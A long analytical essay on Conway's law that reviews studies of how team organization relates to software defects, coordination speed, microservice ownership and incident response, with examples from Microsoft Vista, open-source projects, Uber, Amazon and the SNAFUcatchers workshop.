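| Former engineers | People who edited it and then left the company | 0 |
| Edits | Times that somebody changed its source code | 250 |
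| Depth of ownership | How far down the hierarchy one finds the manager whose staff made over 75% of the edits | Level 2 |
| Share of the organization | That manager's staff, as a share of the larger organization they belong to | 7 of 30 |
| Edits from the owning organization | Share of edits by people in that larger organization | 200 of 250 |
| Engineers under the owner | Share of the binary's engineers who report to that manager | 5 of 32 |
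| Organizations involved | Organizations that made more than 10% of the edits | 2 |

In the example, five engineers under one junior manager made 190 of the 250 edits, and the other 27 engineers made the remaining 60. Counting engineers alone would therefore make ownership look more scattered than it is. Nagappan and colleagues expected more failures in binaries that many people had edited, that had lost many of their engineers, or that had no clear owner low in the hierarchy.

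The researchers fitted a statistical model to a random two-thirds of the binaries (2,268) and used it to predict which of the other 1,136 would be failure-prone in the first six months after release. They repeated the random split 50 times. Precision is the share of flagged binaries that were failure-prone, and recall is the share of failure-prone binaries that the model flagged. They also built separate models from measures used in earlier studies.

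| Information in the model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Code churn (how much and how often the code changed) | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Code complexity | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Test coverage | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

The organizational model did best on both measures. A later version of the table in O'Reilly's *Making Software* adds a model based on social network measures, which had a precision of 76.9% and a recall of 70.5%. O'Reilly's *Organizational Complexity Within Microsoft* concludes that anyone who wants to know whether a piece of Vista has bugs will learn more from how its authors were organized than from the code.

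That conclusion slightly overstates the value of the organization chart. The number of edits appears in both the organizational model and the churn model, and counting edits or engineers doesn't require an organization chart. The organizational model also had eight measures, while the churn model had three. Nagappan and colleagues found that all eight contributed to the prediction, but their comparison doesn't show how much of the organizational model's advantage came from the hierarchy itself.

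### Why good prediction does not show cause

Suppose one Vista binary does an unusually difficult job and much of Windows relies on it. Many organizations will need changes to it, so many engineers will edit it. It will also fail more often, because the job is difficult and customers use it constantly. The organizational measures would predict those failures even if scattered ownership did no harm, in which case Microsoft would gain nothing by restricting edits to one team. Bugs can also cause the edits. If testers find many faults before release, managers may send in engineers from elsewhere to fix them, and the binary will look badly organized because of those faults.

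Nagappan and colleagues compared a separate model for each kind of information. They did not report whether organization still mattered among binaries with similar complexity, churn and use. Random splits guard against a model that fits only the data it was built on, but all 50 splits came from one release of one product, so a distortion in that data could affect every split.

The study also did not measure conversations or whether the engineers' ties matched the dependencies in the code. A binary owned by one team would score well even if that team never spoke to the teams whose code relied on it. The results therefore concern scattered ownership rather than the missing coordination that Cataldo and Herbsleb studied.

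Two later studies of Vista, led by Christian Bird with Nagappan and Murphy among the coauthors, help separate some of the possible causes. *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?* (2009) compared binaries written at one location with binaries written at several and found a negligible difference in failures, which shrank further after adjusting for the number of developers. Distance alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the earlier result. *Don't Touch My Code!* (2011) found that binaries in Vista and Windows 7 failed more often when many people with little experience of them had changed them. This fits the idea that people damage code they don't understand, although difficult code could also attract occasional contributors.

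An organization can formally give a binary a clear owner even when hardly anyone working on it has worked on a previous release of it. In Nagappan and colleagues' data, a binary that had shipped in an earlier version of Windows had 31 engineers on average during Vista's development. Only two of them had changed the same binary for Windows Server 2003, the version before Vista. Another 15 had contributed code to earlier versions of Windows, and the remaining 14 had contributed none.

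### No effect in 25 open-source projects

*In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence* (2021), by Mauerer, Joblin and colleagues, looked for benefits of congruence in 25 large open-source projects, including the Hadoop and Cassandra data systems. It found no meaningful relation between congruence and bugs or churn. The researchers treated persistently high churn as a sign of poor quality.

They looked for two patterns in the records of each project. In one, two developers change the same file. In the other, they change two files that depend on each other. If the developers also communicate, the pattern is matched; otherwise it is unmatched. With $M$ matched and $U$ unmatched patterns, one of their measures is

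$$r = 2\,\frac{U-M}{U+M}.$$

$r$ runs from −2, when every pattern is matched, to 2, when none is. If $c = M/(M+U)$ is the matched share, then $r = 2 - 4c$, so $r$ carries the same information as a congruence score computed over patterns. The four teams from the earlier example have two matched and two unmatched patterns, so $r = 0$ and $c = 50\%$. Mauerer and colleagues also used the difference between $U$ and $M$ divided by the length of the file.

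A null result can come from a poor measure, so the researchers tried many combinations. They identified dependencies by which files were changed together, by references in the code and by similarities in the files' text. They measured communication using mailing lists, issue trackers, where people report and discuss problems, and both together. They also compared the real networks with randomly rearranged versions. The real patterns almost never looked like chance, so the records did contain structure, even though it did not predict quality.

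A regression for each three-month period estimated how congruence related to quality among files that were similar in other respects. Only the length of the file and the number of developers had a consistent relation with bugs. Congruence rarely made up more than 10% of the combined weight of all the factors in the model, and often less than 5%. It also went with fewer bugs in one quarter and more in another. Comparing congruence with quality one period earlier or later made no difference.

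The finding that the number of developers matters agrees with the Vista study, which used that number as one of its eight measures. But once Mauerer and colleagues accounted for how many people had changed a file, whether those people communicated had almost no further relationship to its bugs. They conclude that managers should spend their limited time on things like testing and knowledge of tools rather than on arranging communication to reduce bugs. They add that it matters little in practice whether Conway's law is true.

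Their data support the advice about bugs fairly well, at least for projects of this kind. The remark about Conway's law goes beyond the data, because the study did not examine how long work took, what it cost, or whether the organization had prevented a better design. Mauerer and colleagues also acknowledge that all 25 projects had average levels of coupling between their parts. Congruence might matter more in a highly coupled system, where developers are less free to work independently.

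### Can both results be right?

Mauerer and colleagues suggest that their disagreement with Cataldo's group is mainly about how to interpret the numbers. In one of the earlier analyses, the coefficient for team-based congruence was −0.05, compared with −0.4 for the priority of a request and 0.31 for the size of the change. An effect that small can be statistically detectable but too small to justify a reorganization. The failure results from the two firms support this interpretation, since even the largest difference in congruence at the car-software firm was associated with only a 7.6% change in the estimated probability of failure. In the open-source projects, helpful associations were slightly more common than harmful ones, which is roughly what we would expect if the benefit were very small.

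The choice of outcome explains another part of the disagreement. Mauerer and colleagues did not measure how long tasks took, so their results don't challenge Cataldo and Herbsleb's findings on speed. Missing conversations could easily slow people down without leaving more bugs in the finished code, for instance if developers discover each misunderstanding during testing and fix it. But the choice of outcome can't explain the disagreement about failures, because both studies looked at defects in files. Cataldo and Herbsleb checked whether a file had any field defect, while Mauerer and colleagues mainly measured how many bugs a file had for its length, leaving out files with none. When Mauerer and colleagues put the bug-free files back in, they reached essentially the same conclusion, though their models fitted those data less well.

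Firms and volunteers may also differ, since the review of 142 studies found much weaker mirroring in open projects. A firm assigns people to tasks whether or not they understand the neighboring code, while volunteers can choose work that needs little discussion. However, Cataldo and Herbsleb cite research by Wagstrom and colleagues in which open-source developers with higher congruence performed better as individuals. The existing data are not enough to settle the matter, because the studies of firms also measured communication and quality differently from the studies of open projects. Mauerer and colleagues consider the distinction minor, because many firms now use open-source tools and methods.

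Open-source developers may also coordinate by reading public discussions. If Alice explains a change on a mailing list and Bob reads it without replying, they have coordinated, but the records show no tie between them. In HBase, a database project that Mauerer and colleagues use as a guide to the others, the median value of $r$ was 2, which means that none of the expected exchanges appeared in the records for at least half of the files. Either these developers communicated very little or the researchers couldn't see much of their communication. At the storage company, everyone could read the chat logs through a web page, yet direct exchanges in chat were still associated with faster work and fewer failures. This counts somewhat against reading as the explanation, but neither study recorded who read what, so neither can test it properly.

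Finally, congruence might matter between teams but not between individuals who edit files. Mauerer and colleagues allow for this when they say that any effect must lie at a higher level than pairs of files. Their data can't be used to check, because open-source projects rarely have formal teams. The storage company's data allow a partial check, because comments and chat linked individual developers regardless of team. Congruence on those measures was also associated with fewer failures, so team boundaries can't be the whole explanation.

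Together, the studies suggest that work takes modestly longer when firms leave required coordination undone, with little or no effect on the average number of bugs. Averages may hide the cases that matter most, because one missed dependency can do far more damage than many small faults. A misspelled label and a fault that charges thousands of customers twice each count as one bug. Congruence also counts only the dependencies that researchers can find in the records. If shipping and invoicing have never changed together and neither calls the other, the matrix of required coordination has a zero for that pair. The two teams could then have perfect congruence until shipping first splits an order into two parcels and exposes a dependency between them.

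## Do service architectures give every part one clear owner?

Conversations between teams take time, and people often miss the dependencies they need to discuss. A firm can arrange its software so that teams have less to discuss. Many firms hoped to do this with microservices, by splitting an application into services, giving each one to a small team, and letting every team release its changes without waiting for the others.

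James Lewis and Martin Fowler set out the reasoning in their article *Microservices* (2014). Firms had often divided the work on large applications by technology, with one team for the user interface, another for the server programs and a third for the database. Even a simple change could then require a project involving all three teams. On a podcast by the consultancy Thoughtworks, Lewis recalled a client that expected to take three to six months to add one field to a web form. Some teams avoided such delays by forcing new logic into whichever program they had access to. Lewis and Fowler considered the resulting mess an example of Conway's law.

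Lewis and Fowler recommended dividing the application by business capability instead. The shipping team in the online shop would have its own designers, programmers and database specialists, so it could add a box for delivery instructions by itself. They acknowledged that teams would still have to coordinate when an interface changed. They also wanted each team to keep its product throughout the product's life rather than hand it to a maintenance group. Amazon already worked this way. In 2006 its chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, summed up the policy to ACM Queue as "You build it, you run it". He said each service had a team "completely responsible" for it, from deciding what it should do to operating it.

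### Choosing teams to get an architecture

Fowler describes a friend who became the architect of a large program with six teams in different cities. The friend decided that there would be six major subsystems before he had any idea what they would be. He treated the organization as fixed and fitted the design to it. In the inverse Conway maneuver, managers instead choose the architecture they want, then change the teams to produce it. Thoughtworks described the idea in its guide to software techniques as the *Inverse Conway Maneuver* (2015) and credits it to a 2010 article by Jonny LeRoy and Matt Simons.

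The maneuver assumes that a company's organization causes its system's design, which is harder to establish than a match between the two. It also assumes that the design is easy to change. Verraes (2022), in *Conway’s Law Doesn’t Apply to Rigid Designs*, observed that more and more organizations reorganize on this principle without getting the system they want, and argued that a reorganization can't fix a broken design. Suppose four new teams take over a monolithic shop application in which every module reads and writes the same database tables. However the work is divided among them, no team can safely change a table without asking the other three.

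Lewis and Fowler preferred each service to manage its own database, which removes that obstacle but lets teams develop different ideas of the same thing. In their example, a "customer" may exist for sales but not for support, or may have attributes that mean subtly different things to each. The shop's double billing came from such a difference over what counts as an order.

### How much can one team hold in mind?

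A team can fully own a service only if its members understand it. In *Microservices*, a talk on "software that fits in your head", North wanted to make it as likely as possible that everyone knows what is going on in the code. He thought this required consistency, so that people can make reasonable guesses about unfamiliar parts, and replaceability, so that they can easily discard code and write something better.

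Skelton and Pais (2019), in *Monoliths vs Microservices is Missing the Point*, applied the idea to teams. They advised firms to limit the size of each service to what its team can handle, and to leave no service without an owner. By a team they meant a long-lived group of fewer than about nine people. They borrowed the term cognitive load from the psychologist John Sweller, who used it for the total mental effort in a person's working memory. In their version, a programmer building a banking application carries three kinds of load:

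- Intrinsic load comes from the basic skills of the job, such as knowing how to define a class in the Java language.
- Extraneous load comes from distractions, such as trying to remember an awkward procedure for releasing the application.
- Germane load comes from the business problem, such as how bank transfers work.

Skelton and Pais wanted firms to cut each team's extraneous cognitive load as far as possible so that it could focus on the business problem. Other teams can help, for instance by running a shared platform or taking over a component that needs specialist mathematics.

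Skelton and Pais's main example is a large retailer that formed a team in 2016 to build a mobile site for one new market. The team did well, so managers asked for sites in more markets, and the team added a content system, a product catalog and a set of common services. By then its members had begun to specialize, and requests for different markets were delaying each other. Two senior architects proposed splitting the team. The others resisted because they felt they worked well together, but eventually agreed. One team took the customer-facing sites and the other took the content system and common services. Skelton and Pais report that both teams could then deliver more independently.

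The retailer also reworked its code at the time of the split, so we can't tell from the example how much the new teams contributed. Skelton and Pais didn't measure anyone's cognitive load either. Their rule also doesn't specify how the knowledge is spread within a team. They want software that fits "in our heads as a team", and a team of eight could meet that standard even if no member could explain the entire service.

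### One service per developer in 38 projects

In *One Microservice per Developer*, Amoroso d'Aragona, Li and colleagues (2023) checked whether open-source developers keep to one service each. They started with an existing collection of 145 projects and kept the 38 that had at least two services with recent changes. These contained 379 services, 155 of them in a single project. The researchers noted who made each change in a project's history and matched the path of each modified file to a service's folder, leaving out documentation and setup files.

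In only two of the 38 projects did every developer stay within one service. Developers who worked on several services might have changed jobs within the project, so the researchers also counted how often each developer returned to a service after working on another. The median number of returns per developer was zero in 53% of the projects, between one and ten in 34%, and above ten in 13%. Amoroso d'Aragona and colleagues conclude that developers mostly work on several services in parallel, but a median of zero in over half the projects suggests that many developers either stayed with one service or never returned to one they had left.

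In 16 projects, one contributor had worked on every service, and in another 10, several contributors had. These people may know how the parts fit together, although someone can change a file in every service without understanding any of them. In the largest project, one person had changed 154 of the 155 services.

The study doesn't show how many services lacked a clear owner, because it did not identify each service's main developer or team. If Alice makes 190 of the 200 changes to order processing and Bob fixes one typing error there, the service counts as having a shared developer if Bob also works on shipping. The usual advice is also about teams, whereas the study counted individual developers. If a team of three owns shipping and invoicing and its members work on both, the two services count as sharing developers, even though everybody knows whom to ask about either. Open-source volunteers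 often have no formal teams, so the result may not apply well to firms.

### Developers who tie services together

Li, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Organizational Decoupling in Microservices Through Key Developer Allocation*, used a measure that gives little weight to an occasional fix. Two services have high organizational coupling when the same developers contribute heavily to both and keep switching between them. Let $A$ and $B$ be the number of lines that one developer changed in each service, $n$ the number of commits (recorded sets of changes) the developer made to the two services, and $k$ the number of switches between them. The coupling due to that developer is

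$$OC = \frac{2AB}{A+B} \times \frac{k}{2(n-1)}.$$

The first factor is the harmonic mean of $A$ and $B$, which stays small unless both are large. The second rises with the frequency of switching. A commit that changes both services counts as two switches, which is presumably why the denominator contains a 2.

Suppose Alice makes six commits and changes 400 lines in total. The table shows three ways she might divide her work between order processing (O) and shipping (S).

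| Lines changed (O / S) | Order of commits | Switches | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 / 100 | O S O S O S | 5 | 75 |
| 300 / 100 | O O O S S S | 1 | 15 |
| 399 / 1 | O O O O O S | 1 | 0.2 |

Li and colleagues add up these scores over all pairs of services and all developers to get the coupling for a whole project. They tried the method on ARC, an open-source project with 16 services, using 1,331 commits by 61 contributors between 2020 and 2024. They also identified three types of "key developers": those with broad knowledge of the files, those who knew certain files that nobody else did, and those who connected different groups. For 12 of the 16 services, the same person ranked first in all three categories.

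Key developers caused 97.68% of the coupling, but people who touch many files and connect different groups are almost bound to work across services. Coupling rose in the second year and then fell steeply. The final year accounted for about 1% of the four-year total, all of it produced by five people. Li and colleagues treat the fall as a sign of better organization. They worry that coupling degrades an architecture over time, but they did not measure degradation, and they acknowledge that one project can't confirm this.

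Coupling may also be useful. A developer who regularly changes both the shipping and invoicing services is well placed to notice that the two define an order differently. The busiest developers at the data storage company that Cataldo and Herbsleb studied may have done this. If ARC's coupling fell because fewer people worked on more than one service, its services may have gained clearer owners while the project lost people who understood how the services fit together.

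### What people mean by an owner

Researchers measure ownership in so many ways that their results are hard to combine. *A Mosaic of Perspectives* (Suomi, Ihantola and colleagues, 2025) cites a review by Koana and colleagues that found 28 definitions of ownership. The definitions differ in what is owned (such as code, a bug or a requirement), who owns it (a developer, a manager or an organization) and whether ownership is shared.

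Many studies infer the owner from a program's history, but they use different parts of it. The 2011 study of Windows measured each contributor's share of commits and found a link between having many minor contributors and failures. Koana and colleagues repeated the study and did not find that link. Rahman and Devanbu looked at who had written each line and found that faulty code was more likely to come from a single author.

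Managers may also assign a component to one team while another does most of the work on it. This can happen when a team needs a change in a service it relies on and makes the change itself, which leaves the official owner responsible for code that other people wrote. Suomi and colleagues report a study by Zabardast and colleagues in which technical debt, the shortcuts that make later changes harder, built up faster in such components.

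Ownership can also be a feeling. According to Suomi and colleagues' summary, Sedano and colleagues found that developers felt more ownership of their team's code when they understood the system around it and had contributed to it. Knowledge that stays with a few people, a growing code base and pressure to deliver can all weaken that feeling. So even if a manager can name an owner quickly, the team may need months of work on the service before it can do the job.

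### Uber's 2,200 services

Around 2012, the ride-hailing firm Uber ran mostly on two monoliths. One fault could bring down all of Uber's service, and releases were risky and slow. Uber's engineers recalled in *Service-Oriented Architecture* that programmers needed "tribal knowledge" to attempt a single change. Uber therefore moved to microservices. Gluck (2020), in *Introducing Domain-Oriented Microservice Architecture*, credits the move with greater reliability, clearer ownership and more freedom for each team, and says Uber could not have reached its scale without it.

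Uber's engineering staff then grew from hundreds to thousands, and its services to about 2,200. Gluck describes one case in which engineers had to work through about 50 services across 12 teams to find the root cause of a problem. Calls between services could run many layers deep, so a delay in one service could cause problems in others whose developers had never dealt with it. One simple integration involved ten separate points in the system.

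Ownership had also become less clear. Gluck writes that teams were building code inside each other's services, changing each other's data models and even deploying services on behalf of their owners. Some services looked independent but had to be deployed together for any change to be safe. He calls such a group a "networked monolith". Its teams have the extra work of running separate services but can't release them when they like.

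Uber addressed this by grouping related services into domains, such as fares, map search, or the matching of riders with drivers. Each domain has a gateway, a single entry point that other teams call instead of the services behind it. Uber also sorted the domains into five layers, from general infrastructure at the bottom to connections with the outside world at the top, and allowed a domain to depend only on the layers below its own. The engineers assigned all 2,200 services to 70 domains and had implemented roughly half of the domains by the time Gluck wrote.

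Uber's domains did not always match its organization. Its maps group had 80 services in three domains, each with its own gateway. The engineers drew domain boundaries by what the services did and let one part of the company hold several domains, which departs from a strict reading of Conway's law.

Gluck reports that, with fewer points of contact, connecting a new feature to a platform took 25–50% less time. For one early user of the new design, the time to schedule and integrate a feature fell from three days to three hours. The firm could also rewrite two large platforms behind their gateways without forcing the hundreds of services that depended on each to change. These are the firm's own figures from the first phase of its project, and they concern building and replacing software. A gateway reduces what a team must know to use a domain, but it may help much less when something inside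 the domain fails, since engineers looking for the cause may still have to go through the services behind the gateway.

An Uber engineer quoted in High Scalability's *One Team at Uber is Moving from Microservices to Macroservices* wrote that the number of services was still growing overall, though it was level or falling in some groups, and that the critical services no longer looked much like classic microservices. Uber has since described how it centralized deployment, so that an infrastructure group manages the machines independently of the services running on them. This spares the teams that build and run those services some extraneous load, but they no longer control everything that can make their services fail.

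### When the owner leaves

An orphaned service is one that still runs after its owner has gone. The firm's records may list no owner, or they may list a team that inherited the service in a reorganization and has never changed it. None of the studies here counted orphaned services, so it is unclear how common they are.

Suomi and colleagues cite a study by Herzig and Nagappan, who found that sets of software tests were less effective when the engineers who owned them had left the company. The study covered tests rather than services, but both need someone who remembers what they are for. In ARC, nine key developers caused coupling in the first year, and at most one of them still did in the fourth. Those who stopped may have left or only narrowed their work, but Li and colleagues observe that the group of key developers can change dramatically as people leave.

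The services turn over as well. Gluck calculated that half of Uber's microservices churned every 1.5 years. If that rate held, only a quarter of today's services would remain after three years. This limits how long any service can go without an owner, but it also makes much of what an engineer learned about how 50 services interact out of date within a couple of years.

Reorganizations add to the problem, and the advice on them conflicts. Skelton and Pais want long-lived teams, while the inverse Conway maneuver asks managers to change the teams whenever they want a different architecture. Lewis's answer, in the Thoughtworks podcast, is to build teams around what a business will always have to do. He describes a retailer of made-to-measure window blinds that used to send someone to measure the window and take a form back to head office, where staff faxed it on. Customers can now measure the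 window with a laser or send a photograph, but the retailer still sells made-to-measure blinds, so the same team could have kept the job throughout.

Written records may help when a service changes owners. Uber required anyone proposing a new service to write down its purpose, design and dependencies for other engineers to discuss. The aim was to improve the design and avoid duplicated work, but a later owner could also learn from the document why the service exists. Under North's idea of replaceability, a team that inherits a small enough service without understanding it can write a new one instead. The team would still need to know what other services expect from the old one, including anything that nobody wrote down.

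### Services with owners and outcomes without them

Even if every service had an attentive owner, a result that several services produce together might not have one. Gluck's article gives an example from Uber. When a driver tries to go online and accept rides, the system runs a series of checks for things like safety and legal compliance, each owned by a different team. Under the new design, every team supplies a small program that returns yes or no, and the driver can't go online if any program returns no. The checks are isolated, so a team can change its own without touching the rest.

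Suppose there are ten checks, and each wrongly rejects 1% of the drivers it should accept. If the errors are independent, the share of eligible drivers who can't work is

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%.$$

Each team sees an error rate of 1% and may reasonably think that acceptable. The loss of almost a tenth of eligible drivers appears only when someone combines the results of all ten checks. Whoever owns that outcome needs to see all the results and be able to get a team to change a check that works well by the team's own standards.

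Amazon's file storage product, S3, had eight services when it launched in 2006 and 262 by 2019, according to figures from Vogels that Killalea cited in a later interview with him. Vogels's policy of making one team fully responsible for each service would give each of the 262 a clear owner, but it would not by itself establish who is responsible when every service works as its team intended and a customer still can't get a file back.

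Skelton and Pais try to close this gap with stream-aligned teams, which have end-to-end responsibility for a slice of the business. In the shop, one such team could own everything from packing an order to charging for it. Because the same people would handle both parcels and bills, they would be more likely to notice that they had counted an order in two different ways. But each service added to the slice gives the team more to keep in mind. The retailer's first team, which owned everything behind its mobile sites, split because that had become too much.

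## Does anyone understand the whole of a large service system?

Like most growing firms, the retailer that split its mobile-site team had each team learn its own services and relied on the teams together to know everything else. How well this works depends on what people need to know and when.

### Four things "understand" can mean

The online shop charged twice for some orders because shipping split them into two parcels and invoicing billed for each parcel. Someone might claim to understand the shop because they can answer any one of these questions.

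| Kind of understanding | Question | What the answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a past event | Why did this customer pay twice? | Knowing both teams' rules and connecting them |
| Predicting the effect of a change | What will happen if we split large orders? | Knowing everything that relies on the old rule |
| Finding the cause of a fault | Customers report double charges. Where is the problem? | Ruling out other causes with the same symptom |
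| Knowing whom to ask | Who can tell us how invoicing counts parcels? | Knowing who works on what |

Explaining a failure is usually easier than predicting it. Once a customer has complained, an engineer knows to look at billing and can work backward. To foresee the double charge before making the change, the shipping team would have to consider every service that uses parcel data, including services it has never heard of. Finding the cause is somewhere in between, because the engineers know the symptom, but a customer who clicked twice or a card company that repeated a charge would produce the same complaint.

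A person may have one of these abilities and lack another. A support manager who has never read any code may know exactly whom to call. An engineer who explained last month's double charges may not be able to predict that more will occur next month.

Knowing whom to ask can substitute for the other three abilities, and large firms depend on this. If the shipping team wonders how invoicing counts parcels, somebody in invoicing can probably tell them within a minute. But the shipping team has no reason to ask about a connection they don't suspect.

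### Questions that nobody in the firm can answer

In *Nobody knows how large software products work*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke describes large technology companies where only a handful of people know whether a given type of user has access to a feature, or even how many plans the company sells. Sometimes nobody knows, and an engineer has to investigate.

Goedecke blames features that affect every other feature. A company that starts selling to large organizations may have to add policy controls to everything it offers, and one that enters a country with strict software laws may have to check everything against them. Suppose the shop adds five such options, and each customer either has or lacks each one. That makes $2^5 = 32$ kinds of customer. With 100 other features, the shop has 3,200 combinations of feature and customer type that somebody might ask about.

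Many of the 3,200 behaviors result from a series of default choices, as Goedecke points out, because nobody designs that many one at a time. The people who document the system are therefore often discovering how it works for the first time, and it keeps changing while they write.

He thinks the best knowledge of a piece of software is usually in the heads of the engineers who work on it every day. In a healthy team, at least one person can often answer a question about the software immediately. A reorganization can destroy this knowledge, and then someone has to read the code, try out the product, or change bits of the program to see what happens. He also finds that most engineers can write software but few can reliably answer questions about it. He guesses that they lack the confidence, because they can test their code but an answer might be completely wrong.

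This is one engineer's experience, and he doesn't count how often such questions come up. The problem he describes is also milder than his title suggests, because although nobody in his examples knows the answer offhand, an engineer can usually find it by looking.

### One person or a chain of people

Software engineers debated early in 2026 whether this kind of ignorance matters. Lorin Hochstein set out four views in *Nobody knows how the whole system works*, a February post on his blog Surfing Complexity. By his account, Simon Wardley thinks it is dangerous to build things without understanding the underlying mechanisms. Bruce Perens thinks this has already happened, since many developers have mistaken ideas about the processors and operating systems their programs run on. Adam Jacob, writing about AI, thinks the benefits of moving further from the mechanism exceed the risks. The engineering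 professor Louis Bucciarelli argued in 1994 that some technologies, such as the telephone system, are too complex for any one person to understand.

Hochstein considers all four correct in their own ways. His example is a common interview question about what happens when you type a web address and press Enter. A candidate might explain how the browser finds the right server and requests a page. Few could also explain how the keystroke interrupts the operating system, how the laptop's Wi-Fi encodes the request as a radio signal, and how transistors carry out logic. Hochstein's former Netflix colleague Brendan Gregg would ask candidates deeper and deeper questions until they ran out of answers, to see whether they would admit they didn't know.

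Wardley replied in the comments that the problem had never been one person's failure to understand everything. An executive who doesn't read code relies on a chain of people who can. The chief technology officer can read it, the engineering managers used to write it, and the senior developers review the work of the juniors. In his words, "comprehension still remains in the chain", or the firm can at least recover it in principle. He worries about code that nobody in the chain has ever understood, which he thinks AI makes more likely.

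Wardley and Bucciarelli can both be right, because Wardley wants somebody to understand each part and Bucciarelli denies that anyone understands the whole. However, Wardley's chain runs from an executive down to the code, while the shop's double charge arises between two teams at the same level. The customer can therefore be charged twice even if both teams' chains are complete.

### What engineers see when a system fails

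SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* (2017) reports on a meeting in New York in March 2017, where about 20 people compared failures. It is named after the blizzard that kept many of them there an extra night. SNAFUcatchers was a consortium of the online marketplace Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University. Each company presented a failure that its engineers had contained before it became a full outage. The Ohio State researchers, who had spent weeks watching engineers work at the companies, led the analysis.

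SNAFUcatchers began from the fact that nobody sees or touches running software directly. Engineers look at screens, type commands and infer the rest from a mental model of how the system works. SNAFUcatchers call the boundary between people and software the line of representation. Each engineer's model is incomplete, differs from everyone else's and goes out of date as the system changes. To work together, engineers therefore need a usable model of their own and some idea of their colleagues' models.

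The report opens with a claim by David Woods of Ohio State, which it calls Woods' Theorem, that as a system becomes more complex, any one person's model of it rapidly becomes less accurate. This isn't a mathematical theorem, and the workshop didn't measure the accuracy of anyone's model. But Conway's arithmetic about pairs of people also applies to pairs of services, which makes the claim plausible. An engineer who can keep track of how 100 pairs of services affect each other can know every pair among ten services, but only about 2% of the pairs among a hundred. Most of the other pairs may not interact, but she can't tell which ones do without looking.

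One company's failure began when engineers set up a single test server. The available version of the Apache web server did not work with a new application, so they changed the setup instructions to install the newest version. An automatic tool that checked those instructions every ten minutes then started installing the new version on several hundred other servers, where Apache failed to start. The site gradually slowed down, and the engineers had to consider how many servers they could lose while they looked for the cause. Some of their monitoring tools also relied on Apache and had stopped working. The site survived on a few servers that still had the old version because their update process was broken.

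At another company, a service that built and tested programs for hundreds of teams became unresponsive. Engineers deleted stale machines, restarted everything and raised a limit on simultaneous work, but the trouble continued. Eventually they suspected a message server that an outside provider ran for them. The provider's console showed the server as healthy, and the provider assured them that the problem was elsewhere. They moved to a new message server anyway, and the service recovered. The engineers had asked the right people but had apparently received a wrong answer.

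### How a log collector slowed down a server

The remaining case from the workshop shows most clearly how parts can behave as intended and still fail together. A normally reliable system was taking far too long to start. Even a simple command, such as listing the files in a folder, took minutes on the main server. Engineers examined that server, the other servers and the internal network, and found nothing unusual. They reconfigured the network to start the system from a backup server. This seemed to work, but then the backup slowed down too, and they began preparing for a major outage.

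The trouble came from Logstash, a program that collected the main server's logs, which are records of what a program does.

| Part | Its job | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Logstash | Process log messages from the main server | It accepted them only now and then |
| Network buffer on the main server | Hold outgoing messages until the receiver takes them | It filled up |
| Logging facility on the main server | Record messages from other programs | It stalled |
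| Snoopy | Record every command that anyone ran | It tried to write to the log and gave up only after a time limit |
| Commands | Start the system, or help engineers examine it | Each one waited for Snoopy |

Only Logstash was behaving erratically. The buffer correctly held messages that had not been collected, and Snoopy tried to record each command before letting it run. The company had installed Snoopy to meet audit requirements and provide accurate timelines for reviewing failures. But if starting the system took 100 commands and each waited two minutes, the delays would total more than three hours.

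Snoopy made the main server depend on Logstash, which received the server's messages. The server could no longer run a command promptly unless Logstash was accepting messages. Most people would expect Logstash to depend on the server instead, and the engineers did not consider a downstream cause until late in their search. Each command they typed during the search also had to wait for Snoopy. When they stopped Logstash, the server finished starting.

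SNAFUcatchers explain the mechanism fully but don't identify who installed Snoopy, who ran Logstash, or whether either of them knew that a stalled log could hold up the server. Perhaps one engineer knew and nobody asked, in which case the company needed a better way to find its own experts. Or perhaps nobody had put the facts together, and the company needed someone to study how the parts worked in combination.

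Companies' own reviews often don't answer this question either. SNAFUcatchers found that postmortems, the meetings where engineers review a failure, concentrate on technical details and rarely consider staffing, management or the pace of development. The people who run them try to deflect criticism of individuals, which encourages honesty but probably also discourages questions about who knew what. Some of what people learn is lost each time it passes between departments or firms, and SNAFUcatchers call public reports of failures "pale and stale" compared with what insiders understand.

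In all three cases, expert engineers were surprised by how their own systems worked. The weaknesses had been there for weeks or months before some minor event exposed them. The engineers predicted badly, but they eventually learned enough to get their systems working again. They started with fragments of a model, formed and abandoned hypotheses, and corrected the model as they went. One participant said that "our skill is in being able to update our model efficiently and appropriately". Because the companies chose their own cases and all three ended well, we can't use the workshop to estimate how often engineers fail to work out what has happened.

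### Why dividing the work makes some failures harder

Hochstein explains this pattern in Surfing Complexity's *The demon of the gaps* (2026). He thinks microservices exist to let an organization grow rather than to let the software grow, because dividing a system limits what each engineer must know. The division also helps when a single component fails, because its owners can find the fault. In the hardest incidents, though, components interact in ways nobody expected. Sometimes customers see a problem even though no service reports an error.

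The organization deliberately divided the system, so each person who responds to such an incident understands only some of its components. The responders must work out together how the components normally interact before they can see what has gone wrong. Hochstein calls the everyday work analysis and the emergency work synthesis. In a follow-up, Surfing Complexity's *Synthesis is harder than analysis*, he uses calculus to compare them. He likens analysis to finding the slope of a curve at a point, which requires knowing only the part of the curve close to that point, and synthesis to finding the area under the curve, which requires knowing all of it.

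A firm may still be right to divide its system, because most working days involve changes to one component, and engineers who had to understand the whole system first would make very few changes. But the firm can easily underestimate the time it loses to the division, because the savings are small and come every day, while the large losses fall on only a few days.

### How often do firms ask the wrong team?

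Knowing whom to ask is the easiest of the four kinds of understanding to measure, because firms record which teams investigate each incident. *Scouts*, by Gao, Yaseen and colleagues (2020), examined nine months of these records at Microsoft. It focused on the team responsible for every switch and router in the company's cloud data centers. Almost everything else relies on this team's equipment, so other teams often suspect it.

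In 58% of the incidents that reached the networking team, at least one team had spent time on a problem that belonged to another team. Either other teams investigated first and the networking team turned out to be responsible, or the networking team investigated and then passed the incident on. The incidents that the networking team resolved involved 1.6 teams on average and 11 at most. Gao and colleagues estimated that better routing across the company could save an average of 97.6 hours of investigation a day.

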